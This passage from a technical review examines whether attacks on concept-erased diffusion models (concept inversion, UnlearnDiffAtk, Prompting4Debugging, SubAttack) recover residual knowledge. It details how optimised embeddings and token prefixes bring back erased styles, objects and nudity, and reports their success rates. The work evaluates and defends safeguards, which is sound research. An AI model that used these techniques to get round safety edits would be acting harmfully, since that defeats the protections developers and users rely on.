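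To the worry that inversion is too powerful, they reply that their measures did register the scrambling. The scrambled church was reconstructed much less accurately than the intact one, and its seed had a likelihood score of 23,890, compared with 23,050. The reply has some force, since 23,890 is about seven standard deviations from the score of typical noise, which shows that the score can flag a picture unlike any photograph. An ordinary photograph of an unfamiliar object is harder to flag, and the dog model's church seeds had unremarkable energy. The later repair, TINA+, would also miss the scrambled church, because it penalises only seeds with too little energy and this one had about 8 percent too much.

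### What carries over to text embeddings

The general objection to the inference still applies in full. The untrained network produced a recognisable Van Gogh with frozen weights and no knowledge of Van Gogh, so the same result from an erased model doesn't show that the model kept the concept. As Shi and colleagues point out, methods for probing erased models supply different information about the concept, so each needs its own false-positive rate, measured on a competent model that lacks the concept.

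The rates of 48 to 88 percent do not apply to concept inversion. Image inversion returns the picture the attacker supplied, and its success rate is the share of supplied pictures it reproduces. Concept inversion fits one much smaller vector to a set of pictures, and that vector has to work from random starting noise, so the sampler can't simply enlarge a stored copy. Experiments with StyleGAN, an older generator that makes a picture in a single pass, show how much the size of the input can matter. In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) used a version trained on human faces to reproduce cats, cars and paintings by optimising 18 vectors of 512 numbers each, but got no reasonable results with only one such vector. Even the larger input had limits, since blending the inputs for two different non-face pictures produced outlines of human faces in between.

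This difference also affects what one can infer when a seed succeeds and a vector fails. On STEREO models, concept inversion brought back Van Gogh's style in 4 percent of cases and the tench in 2 percent, compared with 46 and 66 percent for TINA+. Weng and colleagues found a similar gap on Receler, where vectors reached 56.0 percent and seeds with an empty prompt reached over 92 percent. Xiang and colleagues attribute the advantage of seeds to visual knowledge that text-based attacks can't reach. But a seed also carries far more of the picture than a vector does, which could produce the same gap even if the model had no knowledge of the concept left.

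The untrained network itself would make a poor control for textual inversion. A U-Net with random weights can't turn random noise into a picture of anything, so without any repair the attack would almost certainly score zero. That result would show only that textual inversion needs a working generator, which supporters of the recovery, teaching and rebuilding views already accept.

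## How much information an embedding can carry

In image inversion, the attacker supplies a seed as large as the compressed picture, so the seed can encode the picture. In concept inversion, the attacker can supply only one token embedding, which in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a list of 768 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the embedding takes up 12,288 bits (about 1.5 kilobytes) and the seed takes up 262,144 bits, about 21 times as much.

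An ordinary word carries far less than an optimised vector, although the embedding table also holds 768 numbers for each entry. The user can't alter those numbers, only choose an entry. With 49,408 entries in the vocabulary, one choice conveys at most

$$\log_2 49{,}408\approx 15.6\text{ bits}$$

Three freely chosen tokens therefore carry at most about 47 bits, and five about 78.

The vector's storage capacity is only an upper limit on how much information it contributes to the picture. Many slightly different vectors produce nearly the same images, so the differences between them carry no usable information. The optimiser takes a thousand noisy steps and finds only some of the vectors that would work. Some of the information in the vector may also be unrelated to the concept, such as the overcast sky in several of the photographs.

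How many bits a concept needs depends on the generator. A model that can draw horses and stripes needs very little help to draw something like a zebra, while a model trained only on buildings needs a great deal. Let $B_\theta(C)$ be the smallest number of input bits with which a frozen model with weights $\theta$ draws concept $C$ in, say, half of its images. An attack that reaches this rate with $B$ bits proves that $B_{\text{erased}}(C)\le B$. Residual knowledge, however, requires a comparison between two equally capable generators:

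$$B_{\text{erased}}(C)<B_{\text{never}}(C)$$

Attacks on the erased model cannot show how many bits a model never trained on the concept would need to produce it. Finding out requires testing such a model, unless there is an independent reason to think it would need more bits than the vector can hold. But 12,288 bits is a lot, and nobody has shown that a garbage truck needs more. The argument that the vector is too small to teach the concept is more likely to succeed if the usable capacity is much smaller, or if the attack also works with a much smaller input.

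### What one vector holds in practice

The best measurements of usable capacity come from language models. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a separate vector for each text. They placed the vector in front of the text and optimised it until a frozen language model reproduced the text from the vector. The procedure closely resembles textual inversion, with a passage of text in place of the example images.

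The largest model they tested, Llama-3.1-8B, reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99 percent accuracy. Because much of any passage is predictable, they also measured how many bits of uncertainty about the text the vector removed. For Pythia-160M, a small model whose embeddings also have 768 numbers, one vector removed about 400 bits for passages from books and 500 for strings of random words, which is 3 to 4 percent of the 12,288 bits it could store.

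If Stable Diffusion used its embeddings similarly, one optimised vector would carry about as much information as 25 to 32 freely chosen tokens. This would fit Gal and colleagues' observation that a vector captured details missed by captions of up to thirty words. Because ordinary English is partly predictable, Pythia-160M needed only roughly five bits per token for books. At that rate, a thirty-word caption carries perhaps 200 bits.

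The random strings matter most for the teaching view because no model can have stored a particular string of random words during training, so the order of the words must have come from the vector. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 792 tokens of such strings. Kuratov and colleagues also tested fan fiction published after the models' release, and the models reproduced it about as well as old books that were probably in their training data. A model with frozen weights can therefore produce a successful output even when the information came entirely from the optimised input. The experiment doesn't show a model producing words it had never learned, so even here the vector arranged words the model already knew.

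Usable capacity also depends on the model's weights. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B have embeddings of the same size, but one vector removed about 790 bits of uncertainty for Pythia and 2,120 for Llama. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that better training explains such differences. An erasure method that damages the generator might therefore reduce how much information the model can use from a vector, and the attack would then fail even if part of the concept survived.

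Applying these figures to concept inversion assumes that the text encoder passes a comparable amount of information to the U-Net, and that the U-Net turns unfamiliar text embeddings into visual detail about as readily as a language model copies words. It also assumes that the optimiser can use thirty different photographs to find a vector that works for any starting noise, which is harder than reproducing one fixed text. A few hundred bits is therefore only a reasonable first guess for an image generator.

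### What a prompt can add to frozen weights

Several theorists have asked what a frozen network can do with an optimised input. They mostly study soft prompts, which are trainable vectors placed before a language model's input, and prefix-tuning, which inserts such vectors at every layer. Textual inversion is similar, but it uses a single trainable vector inside a sentence.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, constructed a transformer that can produce any chosen sequence of $N$ tokens when given a single suitable vector. Each number in the vector encodes one output token, and they chose the weights so that the network decodes these numbers. One vector can therefore teach a network a whole sequence, provided the network's weights are suited to decoding it.

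Trained networks have other weights, and for these they derived a limit. Let $t_i$ be the output of an attention layer at position $i$ without the prefix, $s$ the added vector, and $a_i$ the share of its attention that position $i$ gives to $s$. With the prefix in place, the output becomes

$$t_i'=a_iW_vs+(1-a_i)\,t_i$$

The prefix moves every output towards the same vector, $W_vs$. It takes some attention away from the rest of the input, but within that layer it can't change how a position divides its remaining attention.

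They tested the consequences on small transformers trained on four tasks with strings of digits: sorting them in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two. A prefix could make the model perform any of these tasks with at least 90 percent accuracy. In a deeper model, a prefix of twelve vectors reached 93 percent on a new task that combined ascending order with adding one, but only 1 percent on a task that required counting how often each digit occurred. LoRA, which changes the weights, learned the counting task with 92 percent accuracy in a smaller model, using the same number of trainable parameters as a twelve-vector prefix for that model. The prefix still failed at counting in the smaller model, so a lack of trainable parameters does not explain its failure.

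The prefix recovered old skills and built a new one from old ones, but failed to teach an unrelated one. Petrov and colleagues infer from successful adversarial prompts that current alignment methods mask unwanted skills without removing them. Pham and colleagues make the same inference about erased concepts. The 93 percent result is a reason for caution about both inferences, since an attack may also succeed by combining skills that nobody tried to remove.

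The same formula applies to cross-attention in the U-Net. If the new word changed only its own position in the text embedding, it could only move each location's output towards one fixed vector per attention head. But the text encoder works from left to right, so the new word also changes the embedding at every later position, including the padding that fills a prompt up to 77 positions. The effects also accumulate from layer to layer. So the limit is looser for textual inversion than the single-layer formula suggests, and the 1 percent on counting digits can't be used as an estimate for garbage trucks.

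The limit is disputed even for language models. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly changed the attention patterns of large models, and that longer prefixes changed them more, although the models still performed badly. Petrov and colleagues had allowed for changes in later layers and left open how far their limits apply to large models.

Four months later, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proved that adding a prefix to a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function, and gave bounds on the required prefix length. This is compatible with the earlier limit because the theorem proves that suitable weights exist, while the limit applies to weights that training has already fixed. With suitable weights, the prefix can determine the output without changing how the network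 attends to its content. A longer prompt doesn't always compensate for unsuitable weights. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, constructed datasets that a given single-layer transformer can't memorise, however long the prompt.

### Random transformers

The strongest theoretical support for the teaching view comes from Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*. They proved that, for practically any random weights, a soft prompt can make an untrained transformer with one attention layer approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions. A prompt can therefore control what a network computes even if the network has never been trained.

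Their proof constructs the prompt. To approximate a function $f$, they choose $n$ points $x_i$, record the values $y_i$ of the function there, and encode each pair in one prompt vector. When the network receives a new point $x$, its attention to each vector depends on how close $x$ is to $x_i$, and the output is approximately a weighted average:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}k(x,x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}k(x,x_i)},\qquad k(x,x_i)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

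The width $h$ determines how far each point's influence reaches. All the information about $f$ is in the prompt, and the random network only averages it. The untrained U-Net did something similar with the picture stored in the seed.

With one vector ($n=1$), as in concept inversion, the two kernels in this construction cancel, and the network returns $y_1$ whatever the input. For reasonably smooth functions, the error bound falls roughly as $n^{-2/(2+d)}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in which the input varies. With $d=10$, halving the bound takes about 64 times as many vectors. The construction also takes a single point as input, so the network never has to relate several pieces of content to each other, and the limit that Petrov and colleagues derived in 2023 doesn't apply.

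For the theorem to support the teaching view directly, it would have to hold for a single vector, for the layers of a trained text encoder and U-Net, and for vectors that gradient descent can find. The third condition is already a problem in language models. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), prefixes trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 did barely better than always guessing the most common answer, while prefixes trained on the pretrained GPT-2 did as well as other probes or better. Work on erasure lacks this kind of negative control, although a random network is a much weaker control than a competent model that was never trained on the concept.

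Training more of the input makes random networks more capable. Hsu and Lai cite work by Zhong and Andreas (2024), who trained only the embeddings of an otherwise random transformer and got it to do some non-trivial tasks. They trained embeddings for many tokens, while an attacker on an erased model adjusts only one. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) study small sequence models in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat a prompt as evidence that a trained network uses to narrow down which of its training tasks it faces. On this account, some targets can't be reached without changing the weights. Yet they also find that soft prefixes can be effective even in untrained networks, because the prefixes can alter the activations in ways that no real token could.

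### Attacks with a handful of tokens

Requiring the attacker to use real tokens limits more directly what the input can teach the model. Two attacks do this. *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduced UnlearnDiffAtk, which places three optimised tokens before a prompt for a style or an object. It minimises the same denoising loss as textual inversion, but replaces each optimised vector with a token from the vocabulary. *Prompting4Debugging* (Chin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) starts from an image that the original model made and looks for tokens with which the erased model predicts the same noise as the original. One version, P4D-N, replaces the whole prompt with 16 tokens. The other, P4D-K, keeps the prompt and inserts a new token after every third existing token.

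| | Concept inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised input | One vector | 3 tokens | 16 tokens |
| Upper limit | 12,288 bits | 47 bits | 249 bits |
| Concept's name | Replaced | Stays in the prompt | Replaced, though the search may choose it |
| Fitted to | Thirty images of an object | One image | One image |
| Tested on | 500 images per object | The prompt's own seed | Three images per prompt |

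On ESD models, UnlearnDiffAtk raised the share of successful prompts from 14 to 60 percent for churches, from 4 to 54 for parachutes, from 2 to 36 for tench, and from 2 to 24 for garbage trucks. For Van Gogh, the share of pictures in which a classifier ranked his style first rose from 2 to 32 percent. Each figure comes from fifty prompts. Forty-seven bits are too few to describe a church to a generator that has no representation of buildings, so this attack can teach the model almost nothing through the optimised tokens.

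The full prompt, however, contains more than 47 bits because it still includes the concept's name. In a typical prompt, "Garbage truck in silhouette", the words alone would usefully guide a model that had learned about garbage and trucks but had never been trained on garbage trucks. The names "tench" and "Van Gogh" don't describe what they refer to, but the text encoder may still have learned from captions that a tench is a fish.

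When the prompt already contains the concept's name, the extra tokens may only have to change the prompt enough to escape the edit. ESD trained its model on a short string, and a few unfamiliar tokens in front change how the text encoder represents everything that follows. The prefix that brought back one garbage truck was "prob shelters odessa", which names no part of a truck. In a test on nudity prompts, the attack succeeded 76 percent of the time with the new tokens in front and 67 percent with them at the end, where a left-to-right encoder can't use them to change the representation of earlier words. This evidence fits the input-filtering hypothesis rather well.

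Stronger evidence comes from a baseline in the same test, in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the optimised tokens with random text and allowed forty attempts per prompt. Success rose from 20.4 percent without an attack to 57.8 percent, compared with 76.1 percent for the optimised attack. Choosing the best of forty random prefixes conveys at most $\log_2 40\approx5.3$ bits about the target. But it also gives a borderline prompt forty chances to produce the concept. For random changes of seed, they report only the average success per attempt, 14.0 percent, so we can't tell how many prompts would have succeeded with the best of forty seeds.

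Another weakness is that each prefix is tied to one image and one seed. A prefix that works once may have pushed only a single picture over the classifier's threshold, whereas a vector from concept inversion has to work for hundreds of starting noises. Chin and colleagues tried each of their successful nudity prompts on ten new seeds, and on ESD the prompts still worked for about seven of the ten on average. Most of those prompts therefore didn't depend on one lucky seed, though there is no such check for objects or styles.

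P4D-N is a cleaner test in one respect, because the attacker no longer supplies the name. The 16 tokens produced French horns on an ESD model in 62.6 percent of cases, compared with 0.5 percent for 16 random tokens. But 16 tokens hold up to 249 bits, about half of what Pythia-160M could decode from a whole vector, so this is no longer a very small input. The classifier was also lenient. The French horn was the only musical instrument among its ten classes, so it might well have labeled a trumpet as a French horn. However, Chin and colleagues did have people check the pictures that the classifier accepted.

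Success with few bits is evidence against the teaching view but not against the rebuilding view. "Striped horse" takes about 31 bits and gives someone who has never seen a zebra a fair idea of one. "Coiled brass instrument with a wide bell" would fit easily into P4D-N's 16 tokens. A short description works when the listener already knows the parts, and an erased model retains most of them. Telling recovery from rebuilding would require running the same short attack on a model never trained on the concept, or at least checking which words the attack relies on. Chen and colleagues do the latter by restricting the vector to weighted sums of existing token embeddings.

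### How success changes with the size of the input

Longer discrete prompts have not clearly worked better against erased models, although they should, up to a point, if the input teaches the concept. On nudity prompts, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 71 to 76 percent of cases whether it used three tokens or nine. P4D-N succeeded in 54.9, 50.7 and 59.0 percent with 8, 16 and 32 tokens. Different lengths succeeded on different prompts, and at least one of the three lengths worked on 77.9 percent of prompts, which suggests that much depends on where the search ends up.

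These flat results are evidence that the attack is not limited by how much information about the concept it can carry. They could also arise because longer prompts are harder to optimise, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. A comparison in *Prompting4Debugging* shows how large that effect can be. Sixteen continuous vectors can store nearly 800 times as much information as 16 tokens, but they brought back the French horn in only 25.0 percent of cases, against 62.6 percent for the tokens. In other experiments the continuous attack does better, and storage capacity alone does not predict either outcome. For example, Lu and colleagues recovered objects from UCE models in 71.2 percent of images with textual inversion, compared with 26.8 percent with UnlearnDiffAtk.

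The number of vectors seems to matter more when the material is new to a model. Li and Liang found in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) that language models improved as the prefix grew, up to about 10 vectors for turning tables into text and 200 for summarising, and then got slightly worse. When they trained vectors only at the input layer, as textual inversion does, the models did much worse. De Wilde and colleagues likewise needed many vectors for realistic prostate scans, whereas concept inversion can get a church or a garbage truck out of an erased model with one. Residual knowledge in the erased model may explain this difference, but it is also much easier to produce an image that a classifier accepts as a garbage truck than a scan that convinces a radiologist.

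What the dispute needs is a curve of success against capacity for continuous vectors, measured on an erased model and on a matched never-trained one. Neither of the two papers on discrete attacks measures it, since both vary only the number of tokens. An experimenter could vary the capacity of a single vector by confining it to a small random subspace:

$$v=v_0+Az,\qquad z\in\mathbb{R}^k$$

Here $v_0$ is the embedding of a neutral word such as "thing", $A$ is a fixed random matrix with 768 rows and $k$ columns, and the optimiser adjusts only the $k$ numbers in $z$. Rounding each number to $b$ bits gives an input of $kb$ bits.

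1. Let $k$ run from 1 to 768 in doublings, then continue with two, four and more full vectors.
2. Use the same thirty photographs, the same $v_0$ and the same matrices for the original, erased and never-trained models. Repeat each run with several random matrices.
3. Continue every run until the loss stops falling, because small subspaces may need more steps.
4. Generate images from new seeds, and plot the attack success rate against $kb$ on a logarithmic scale.

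If the recovery view is right, the erased model's curve should rise early, close to where the original model's does, and the never-trained model's curve should rise much later or not at all. If the teaching view is right, the curves for the erased and never-trained models should rise together, and only once the input is large. If the rebuilding view is right, those two curves should rise together early for a concept with familiar parts, such as a garbage truck, and late for a concept without familiar parts.

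The horizontal distance between two curves has a natural meaning. At a success rate of 50 percent,

$$\Delta=B_{\text{never}}-B_{\text{erased}}$$

estimates how many bits of description the erased model saves the attacker. If the erased model needed 200 bits and the never-trained model 3,000, the edit would have left behind something worth about 2,800 bits. This would put elicitation, the term language-model researchers use for bringing out an ability that a model already has, on the same scale as teaching: the first should take few bits and the second many.

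Both terms in $\Delta$ are upper estimates, because an optimiser can miss a vector that exists, and a small random subspace may not contain one. The edit can also shift the erased model's curve to the right. If it blocks the region around the concept's name, the attacker needs extra bits to avoid that region, and $\Delta$ will understate what the model kept. Applying the same edit to the never-trained model and measuring how far its curve moves would give some idea of how many extra bits are needed.

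## Attack embeddings restricted to readable words

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced SubAttack, which builds its attack vector entirely from words in the model's own vocabulary. Such a vector seems to point only to content the weights already hold, which an unrestricted vector need not do. If an erased model draws a church from a mixture of "abbey" and "kirk", the attacker has apparently added nothing that the model lacked. Chen and colleagues, who revised their paper in October 2026, conclude that erased models retain the concept through related words. That conclusion depends on how much the restriction to words limits the attacker, who still fits the proportions of the mixture to pictures of the concept.

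### How SubAttack builds its vectors

SubAttack minimises the same denoising loss as concept inversion, but it doesn't adjust the vector directly. If $v_1,\dots,v_N$ are the token embeddings in the vocabulary, the attack vector is

$$v_{\text{att}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i v_i,\qquad \alpha_i=g_\Theta(v_i)\ge 0$$

where $g_\Theta$ is a small neural network that assigns each word its weight.

1. Chen and colleagues generate 100 pictures of the concept with the original model. As the vocabulary, they take the 5,000 tokens most similar to the concept.
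2. The network turns each token embedding into a single number. Its last layer sets negative values to zero, so no word can have a negative weight.
3. The program adds up the weighted embeddings, puts the sum into a sentence in place of the concept's name, and measures the erased model's denoising error on the pictures.
4. It adjusts the weight network to reduce the error, for 500 steps, and leaves the erased model unchanged.
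5. To find another vector, it subtracts from every token embedding the component that lies along the vector it has just found, then trains a new network on what remains. Any sum of these reduced embeddings is perpendicular to the earlier vector.

Chen and colleagues learn five vectors per concept and count a success if any of the five produces it. The weighted sum comes from Conceptor, a method that Chefer, Lang and colleagues developed to interpret unedited models in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* (2023). The weights are non-negative because a list of words to add is easier to read than one that also subtracts words. Only the first vector is strictly such a list. In terms of the original embeddings, the second is $\sum_i\alpha_i v_i-\lambda v_{\text{att},1}$, which subtracts the words of the first if $\lambda$ is positive.

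On ESD models, SubAttack produced Van Gogh's style in 81.00 percent of 900 combinations of prompt and seed, and a church in 91.33 percent. Unrestricted concept inversion reached 75.22 and 82.00 percent. SubAttack had five attempts at each picture and concept inversion had one, so SubAttack's higher rates don't establish that the restriction leaves the attack just as effective. In a smaller test on an ESD model with nudity erased, SubAttack succeeded in 61.7 percent of cases on average with one vector and 78.0 percent with five. A gain of that size from extra attempts would more than account for SubAttack's lead over concept inversion.

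Results for other objects on ESD ranged from 88.67 percent for parachutes to 31.33 percent for garbage trucks and 26.67 percent for tench. Pham and colleagues had brought back garbage trucks in 57.0 percent of images with one unrestricted vector, but they used different pictures and prompts.

### What the words are evidence for

Chen and colleagues read the vectors by taking the fifty words with the largest weights in each, reducing them to stems, and displaying the most frequent stems. The lists for church include "abbey", "mary" and "kirk", the Scottish word for a church. The list for garbage truck on an ESD model includes "dumpster", "bin" and "landfill". For Van Gogh, the lists mix parts of his name with "monet", "munch" and "oats".

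"Dumpster", "bin" and "landfill" fit the rebuilding and recovery views equally well. They name things that go with a garbage truck and that nobody erased, so an attack could rebuild the concept from them. But captions of garbage trucks presumably mention bins and dumpsters too, so a U-Net that still had the concept would probably respond to those words. Chefer and colleagues found similar mixtures in unedited Stable Diffusion, where a snake came out as a "twisted" "gecko" and a camel took its colour and texture from "cashmere". That model had learned to draw snakes and camels, so such a mixture doesn't show that a model has lost the concept.

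"Kirk" looks like better evidence for recovery because it is a synonym for "church", but it is only one of several hundred words in the sum, and its embedding also stands for people called Kirk because CLIP's tokenizer ignores capital letters. If the word alone made the ESD model draw churches, the edit would have missed one of the concept's names. "Abbey" is harder to interpret, since a classifier might well accept a picture of an abbey as a church. Typing the listed words into the erased model as an ordinary prompt would be an easy check.

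The words resemble the concept partly because the network could choose only among the 5,000 tokens most similar to that concept. It was therefore likely to produce related words regardless of what the erased model had kept. Even so, some words fit poorly, such as "undergraduate", the top word in the nudity example that Chen and colleagues print with its weights.

The fifty words are also a small part of the vector. Reaching 90 percent of the squared weight takes 547 tokens for church, 668 for Van Gogh and 1,455 for nudity. Chefer and colleagues had used a penalty to keep the sum of the top fifty words close to the full vector, and found that without it the top fifty didn't necessarily reflect what the network had learned. Chen and colleagues leave the penalty out because the attack works better without it. When they kept only the largest weights of a nudity vector, the concept returned gradually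 as the number of words rose to 1,500. The attack may therefore need many hundreds of words beyond the fifty listed.

Work on language models gives another reason for caution. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) reports optimised prompts that performed within 2 percent of the best ones although their nearest words described an unrelated or even contradictory task. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) repeat the warning in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* and propose getting a description of the prompt from the model's own output instead. SubAttack avoids part of this problem because its words add up to the vector rather than just lying near it. But as Chefer and colleagues point out, many different sums give the same vector, because the vocabulary has far more tokens than the embedding has dimensions.

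One could test how much the church list explains by deleting every religious and architectural word from the vocabulary and running SubAttack again. If a combination of unrelated words, such as "banana" and "tractor", still produces a church, the original list explains very little.

### What non-negative sums can reach

Non-negative weights sound like a strong restriction, but they may exclude almost nothing. Suppose that the token embeddings span all 768 dimensions, and that some strictly positive weights $\lambda_i$ make them cancel out, so that $\sum_i\lambda_i v_i=0$. Any target vector $u$ is then a sum $\sum_i c_i v_i$, possibly with negative weights, and for any number $t$

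$$u=\sum_i\left(c_i+t\lambda_i\right)v_i$$

A large enough $t$ makes every weight positive without changing the sum. Under this condition, any vector that unrestricted concept inversion could find is also a non-negative mixture of words.

Hare and Sun (2025), in *On the Computation of Cosine Measures in High Dimensions*, give an equivalent test: whatever direction one picks, at least one of the vectors must lie within 90 degrees of it. *Simple Complexity Analysis of Simplified Direct Search* (2014) puts the same condition in terms of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the vectors, which must have zero in its interior. If 49,408 embeddings pointed in random directions in 768 dimensions, they would almost certainly pass. Trained embeddings could fail if they all lean to one side. Nobody needs to guess, because one can check the condition on an ordinary computer:

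1. Confirm that the table of embeddings has rank 768.
2. Use linear programming to look for weights $\lambda_i\ge 1$ with $\sum_i\lambda_i v_i=0$. Asking for at least 1, and not just for more than 0, makes no difference, because one can scale all the weights up together.
3. If there are no such weights, look for a direction $u$ with $u^{T}v_i\ge 0$ for every token. One must then exist if the rank is 768, and no non-negative sum can point away from it.
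4. Repeat the check on the 5,000 tokens that SubAttack uses for each concept, since tokens similar to one concept may lean the same way.

A pass would not make every direction equally easy to reach. Hare and Sun also study the cosine measure, which tells how wide the largest gap between the vectors is:

$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\;\max_i\;\frac{v_i^{T}u}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

Computing it exactly is NP-hard, but it is positive if and only if the vectors pass the test above. If it is positive but very small, some directions lie almost at right angles to every word. Reaching them requires large weights that mostly cancel out, and the words at the top of the list are then a poor guide to where the vector points.

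A more direct test would take vectors that concept inversion has already found and calculate how close a non-negative sum can come to each. Angle is a better measure of closeness here than distance. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* that the nearest neighbours of "apple" by angle were "apples", "fruit" and "peach", while the nearest by distance were unrelated fragments. Textual inversion also tends to produce very long vectors, often with lengths above 20, compared with about 0.4 for ordinary tokens. Non-negative sums can be that long too, because doubling every weight doubles the length.

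If the sums can reach nearly everything, the real limits must come from the choice of vocabulary, the weight network and its training. On the ESD model with nudity erased, Chen and colleagues varied the number of tokens:

| Tokens in the vocabulary | SubAttack success |
|---|---|
| 50 | 43.33% |
| 500 | 81.67% |
| 5,000 | 97.56% |
| 10,000 | 70% |
| All | 28.33% |

Adding tokens can only enlarge the set of vectors that non-negative sums can reach, so the drop after 5,000 tokens must come from the weight network or the difficulty of training it. The network computes each weight from the token's embedding, so the weights can't vary independently. Chefer and colleagues introduced the network for that reason, and their results got worse when they optimised each weight separately.

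In principle, though, even the network may exclude little. Imagine that every embedding had a mirror image in the vocabulary. A network with one hidden unit could then compute $\alpha_i=\max(0,w^{T}v_i)$, and the sum would be

$$\sum_i\alpha_i v_i=\tfrac12\sum_i\left(w^{T}v_i\right)v_i$$

If the embeddings span the space, a suitable $w$ can turn this into any vector. Real vocabularies have no such symmetry, but the example shows that a weight network doesn't automatically keep out new information.

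The result with 500 tokens is more informative than the one with 5,000, because reaching every direction in 768 dimensions takes at least 769 vectors. A vocabulary of 500 tokens therefore restricts the attack however their vectors are arranged, and SubAttack still succeeded in 81.67 percent of cases. But these were the 500 tokens closest to the concept, and many were probably near-synonyms that the edit had missed. Chen and colleagues give no such figures for garbage trucks or churches.

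### Transfer to the original model

SubAttack vectors learned on four kinds of erased model also worked on the original model, with success rates of 84 to 93 percent for church and Van Gogh. Chen and colleagues infer that the erased models inherited these associations from the original rather than forming them independently.

This is true of the words themselves by construction, because the four methods edit only the U-Net. The erased models have the same token embeddings and text encoder as the original, so "kirk" has the same relation to "church" in all of them. Transfer back to the original can't show whether the edited U-Net kept anything about churches, just as it couldn't for Van Gogh in the test by Pham and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also tested only pairs of prompt and seed for which the original had already drawn the concept when prompted with its name, which makes high rates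 more likely.

Transfer between erased models is more informative. Readable church vectors learned on ESD succeeded on UCE in 83.77 percent of cases, compared with 70.11 percent for the unrestricted vector from concept inversion and 6.55 percent for the word "church". For Van Gogh, the readable vectors succeeded in 88.89 percent of cases, his name in 71.44 percent and concept inversion in 43.56 percent. The readable vectors had five attempts to concept inversion's one, which may explain part of their advantage. Still, the large Van Gogh gap suggests that mixtures of words depend less on peculiarities of the model they were learned on. This counts against the idea that the attack merely exploits such peculiarities, but the attack could still be rebuilding the concept from related ones, which both erased models kept.

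In the opposite direction, vectors learned on UCE worked on ESD in only 42.44 percent of cases for church and 48.55 percent for Van Gogh. These vectors presumably rely on words that UCE left usable but ESD did not.

### Removing the readable directions

Chen and colleagues turned the attack into a defence, SubDefense, which also serves as a test of where the concept is. They learn a large number of attack vectors, make them the columns of a matrix $V$, and subtract from every token embedding the part that lies in their span:

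$$v'=v-V(V^{T}V)^{-1}V^{T}v$$

They do the same to any vector that concept inversion finds. If the attacks depended only on these directions, removing them should make every attack fail. The table shows success rates on the ESD model with nudity erased, before and after they removed 100 directions. They retrained SubAttack and concept inversion from scratch after the removal.

| Attack | Before | After |
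|---|---|---|
| Concept's name | 18.11% | 0.0% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 51.11% | 4.56% |
| SubAttack | 97.56% | 42.33% |
| Concept inversion | 85.11% | 75.67% |

Concept inversion's success fell by less than ten points after the removal, so it didn't depend on the readable directions. The remaining 668 dimensions evidently contained many vectors that worked, but SubAttack found them much less often, even with five attempts. SubAttack's lower success after the removal is therefore at least partly due to the attack's own limits, and can't be used to measure how much of the concept the model has left.

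When Chen and colleagues applied SubDefense to unedited Stable Diffusion, SubAttack's success on churches fell from 100 to 46.67 percent with 100 directions removed, and to 10 percent with 200. SubDefense changes only the input, so it left the U-Net intact. On the ESD model, removing 100 directions lowered success on churches from 91.33 to 40.22 percent, almost the same drop. So the drop on an erased model doesn't show that the removed directions contained what remained of the concept after the edit.

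Chen and colleagues eventually stopped most concept inversion by removing more directions. The attack succeeded in 37.44 percent of cases with 270 directions removed, 18.11 percent with 350, and 8.89 percent with 390, which is more than half of the 768 dimensions. A CLIP score for how well pictures match ordinary captions fell from 30.13 to 29.58 after 100 directions and to 24.72 after 350, and image quality also worsened. As with gradient ascent, some of the resistance may come from general damage, and removing 390 random directions would show how much.

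The 100 directions also vary between runs. Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure with different pictures and random seeds, and compared the resulting subspaces on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The average overlap was about 0.31, compared with 0.13 for random subspaces of that size, so the runs share some structure, but most of each subspace differs. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the subspace is unique or a complete representation of the concept.

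The removal doesn't test the rebuilding view, because it leaves in place most of the parts an attacker could use to rebuild the style. After Chen and colleagues removed 50 Van Gogh directions, the CLIP score fell by 1.19 points for Van Gogh prompts but only 0.39 for Monet, so an attacker could still draw on Monet's brushwork.

### Readable words for an unfamiliar concept

Nobody appears to have run SubAttack on a concept the model had never seen. The closest experiment is in *Inserting Anybody in Diffusion Models via Celeb Basis* (2023), which aimed to let users put themselves into pictures. The method starts from the names of 691 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion draws well. It finds the main directions in which the embeddings of their first and last names vary, then represents a new person as 1,024 weights on those directions. The generator and text encoder stay frozen. StyleGAN generated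 the test faces, so Stable Diffusion could not have learned them.

A face-recognition network scored the likeness at 0.207, below textual inversion (0.296) but well above DreamBooth (0.051). Human judges gave the method the highest rating for likeness, 3.37 out of 5, against 2.55 for textual inversion. So a mixture of familiar names can convey a stranger's face, at least roughly. This weakens the argument that, since a vector can't teach a model an unknown face, a famous face must have come from the weights.

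The experiment still does not provide the missing control, because its weights can be negative and a pretrained face-recognition network helps to find them. A detector found a face in 81.05 percent of the images when the researchers used that network, and in 55.56 percent when they optimised the weights directly.

A proper control would use things newer than Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data, such as a new kind of vehicle or a new cartoon character.

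1. Collect photographs or drawings of each new thing, and the same number of pictures of churches and garbage trucks. Chen and colleagues trained on pictures from the original model, which can't draw the new things.
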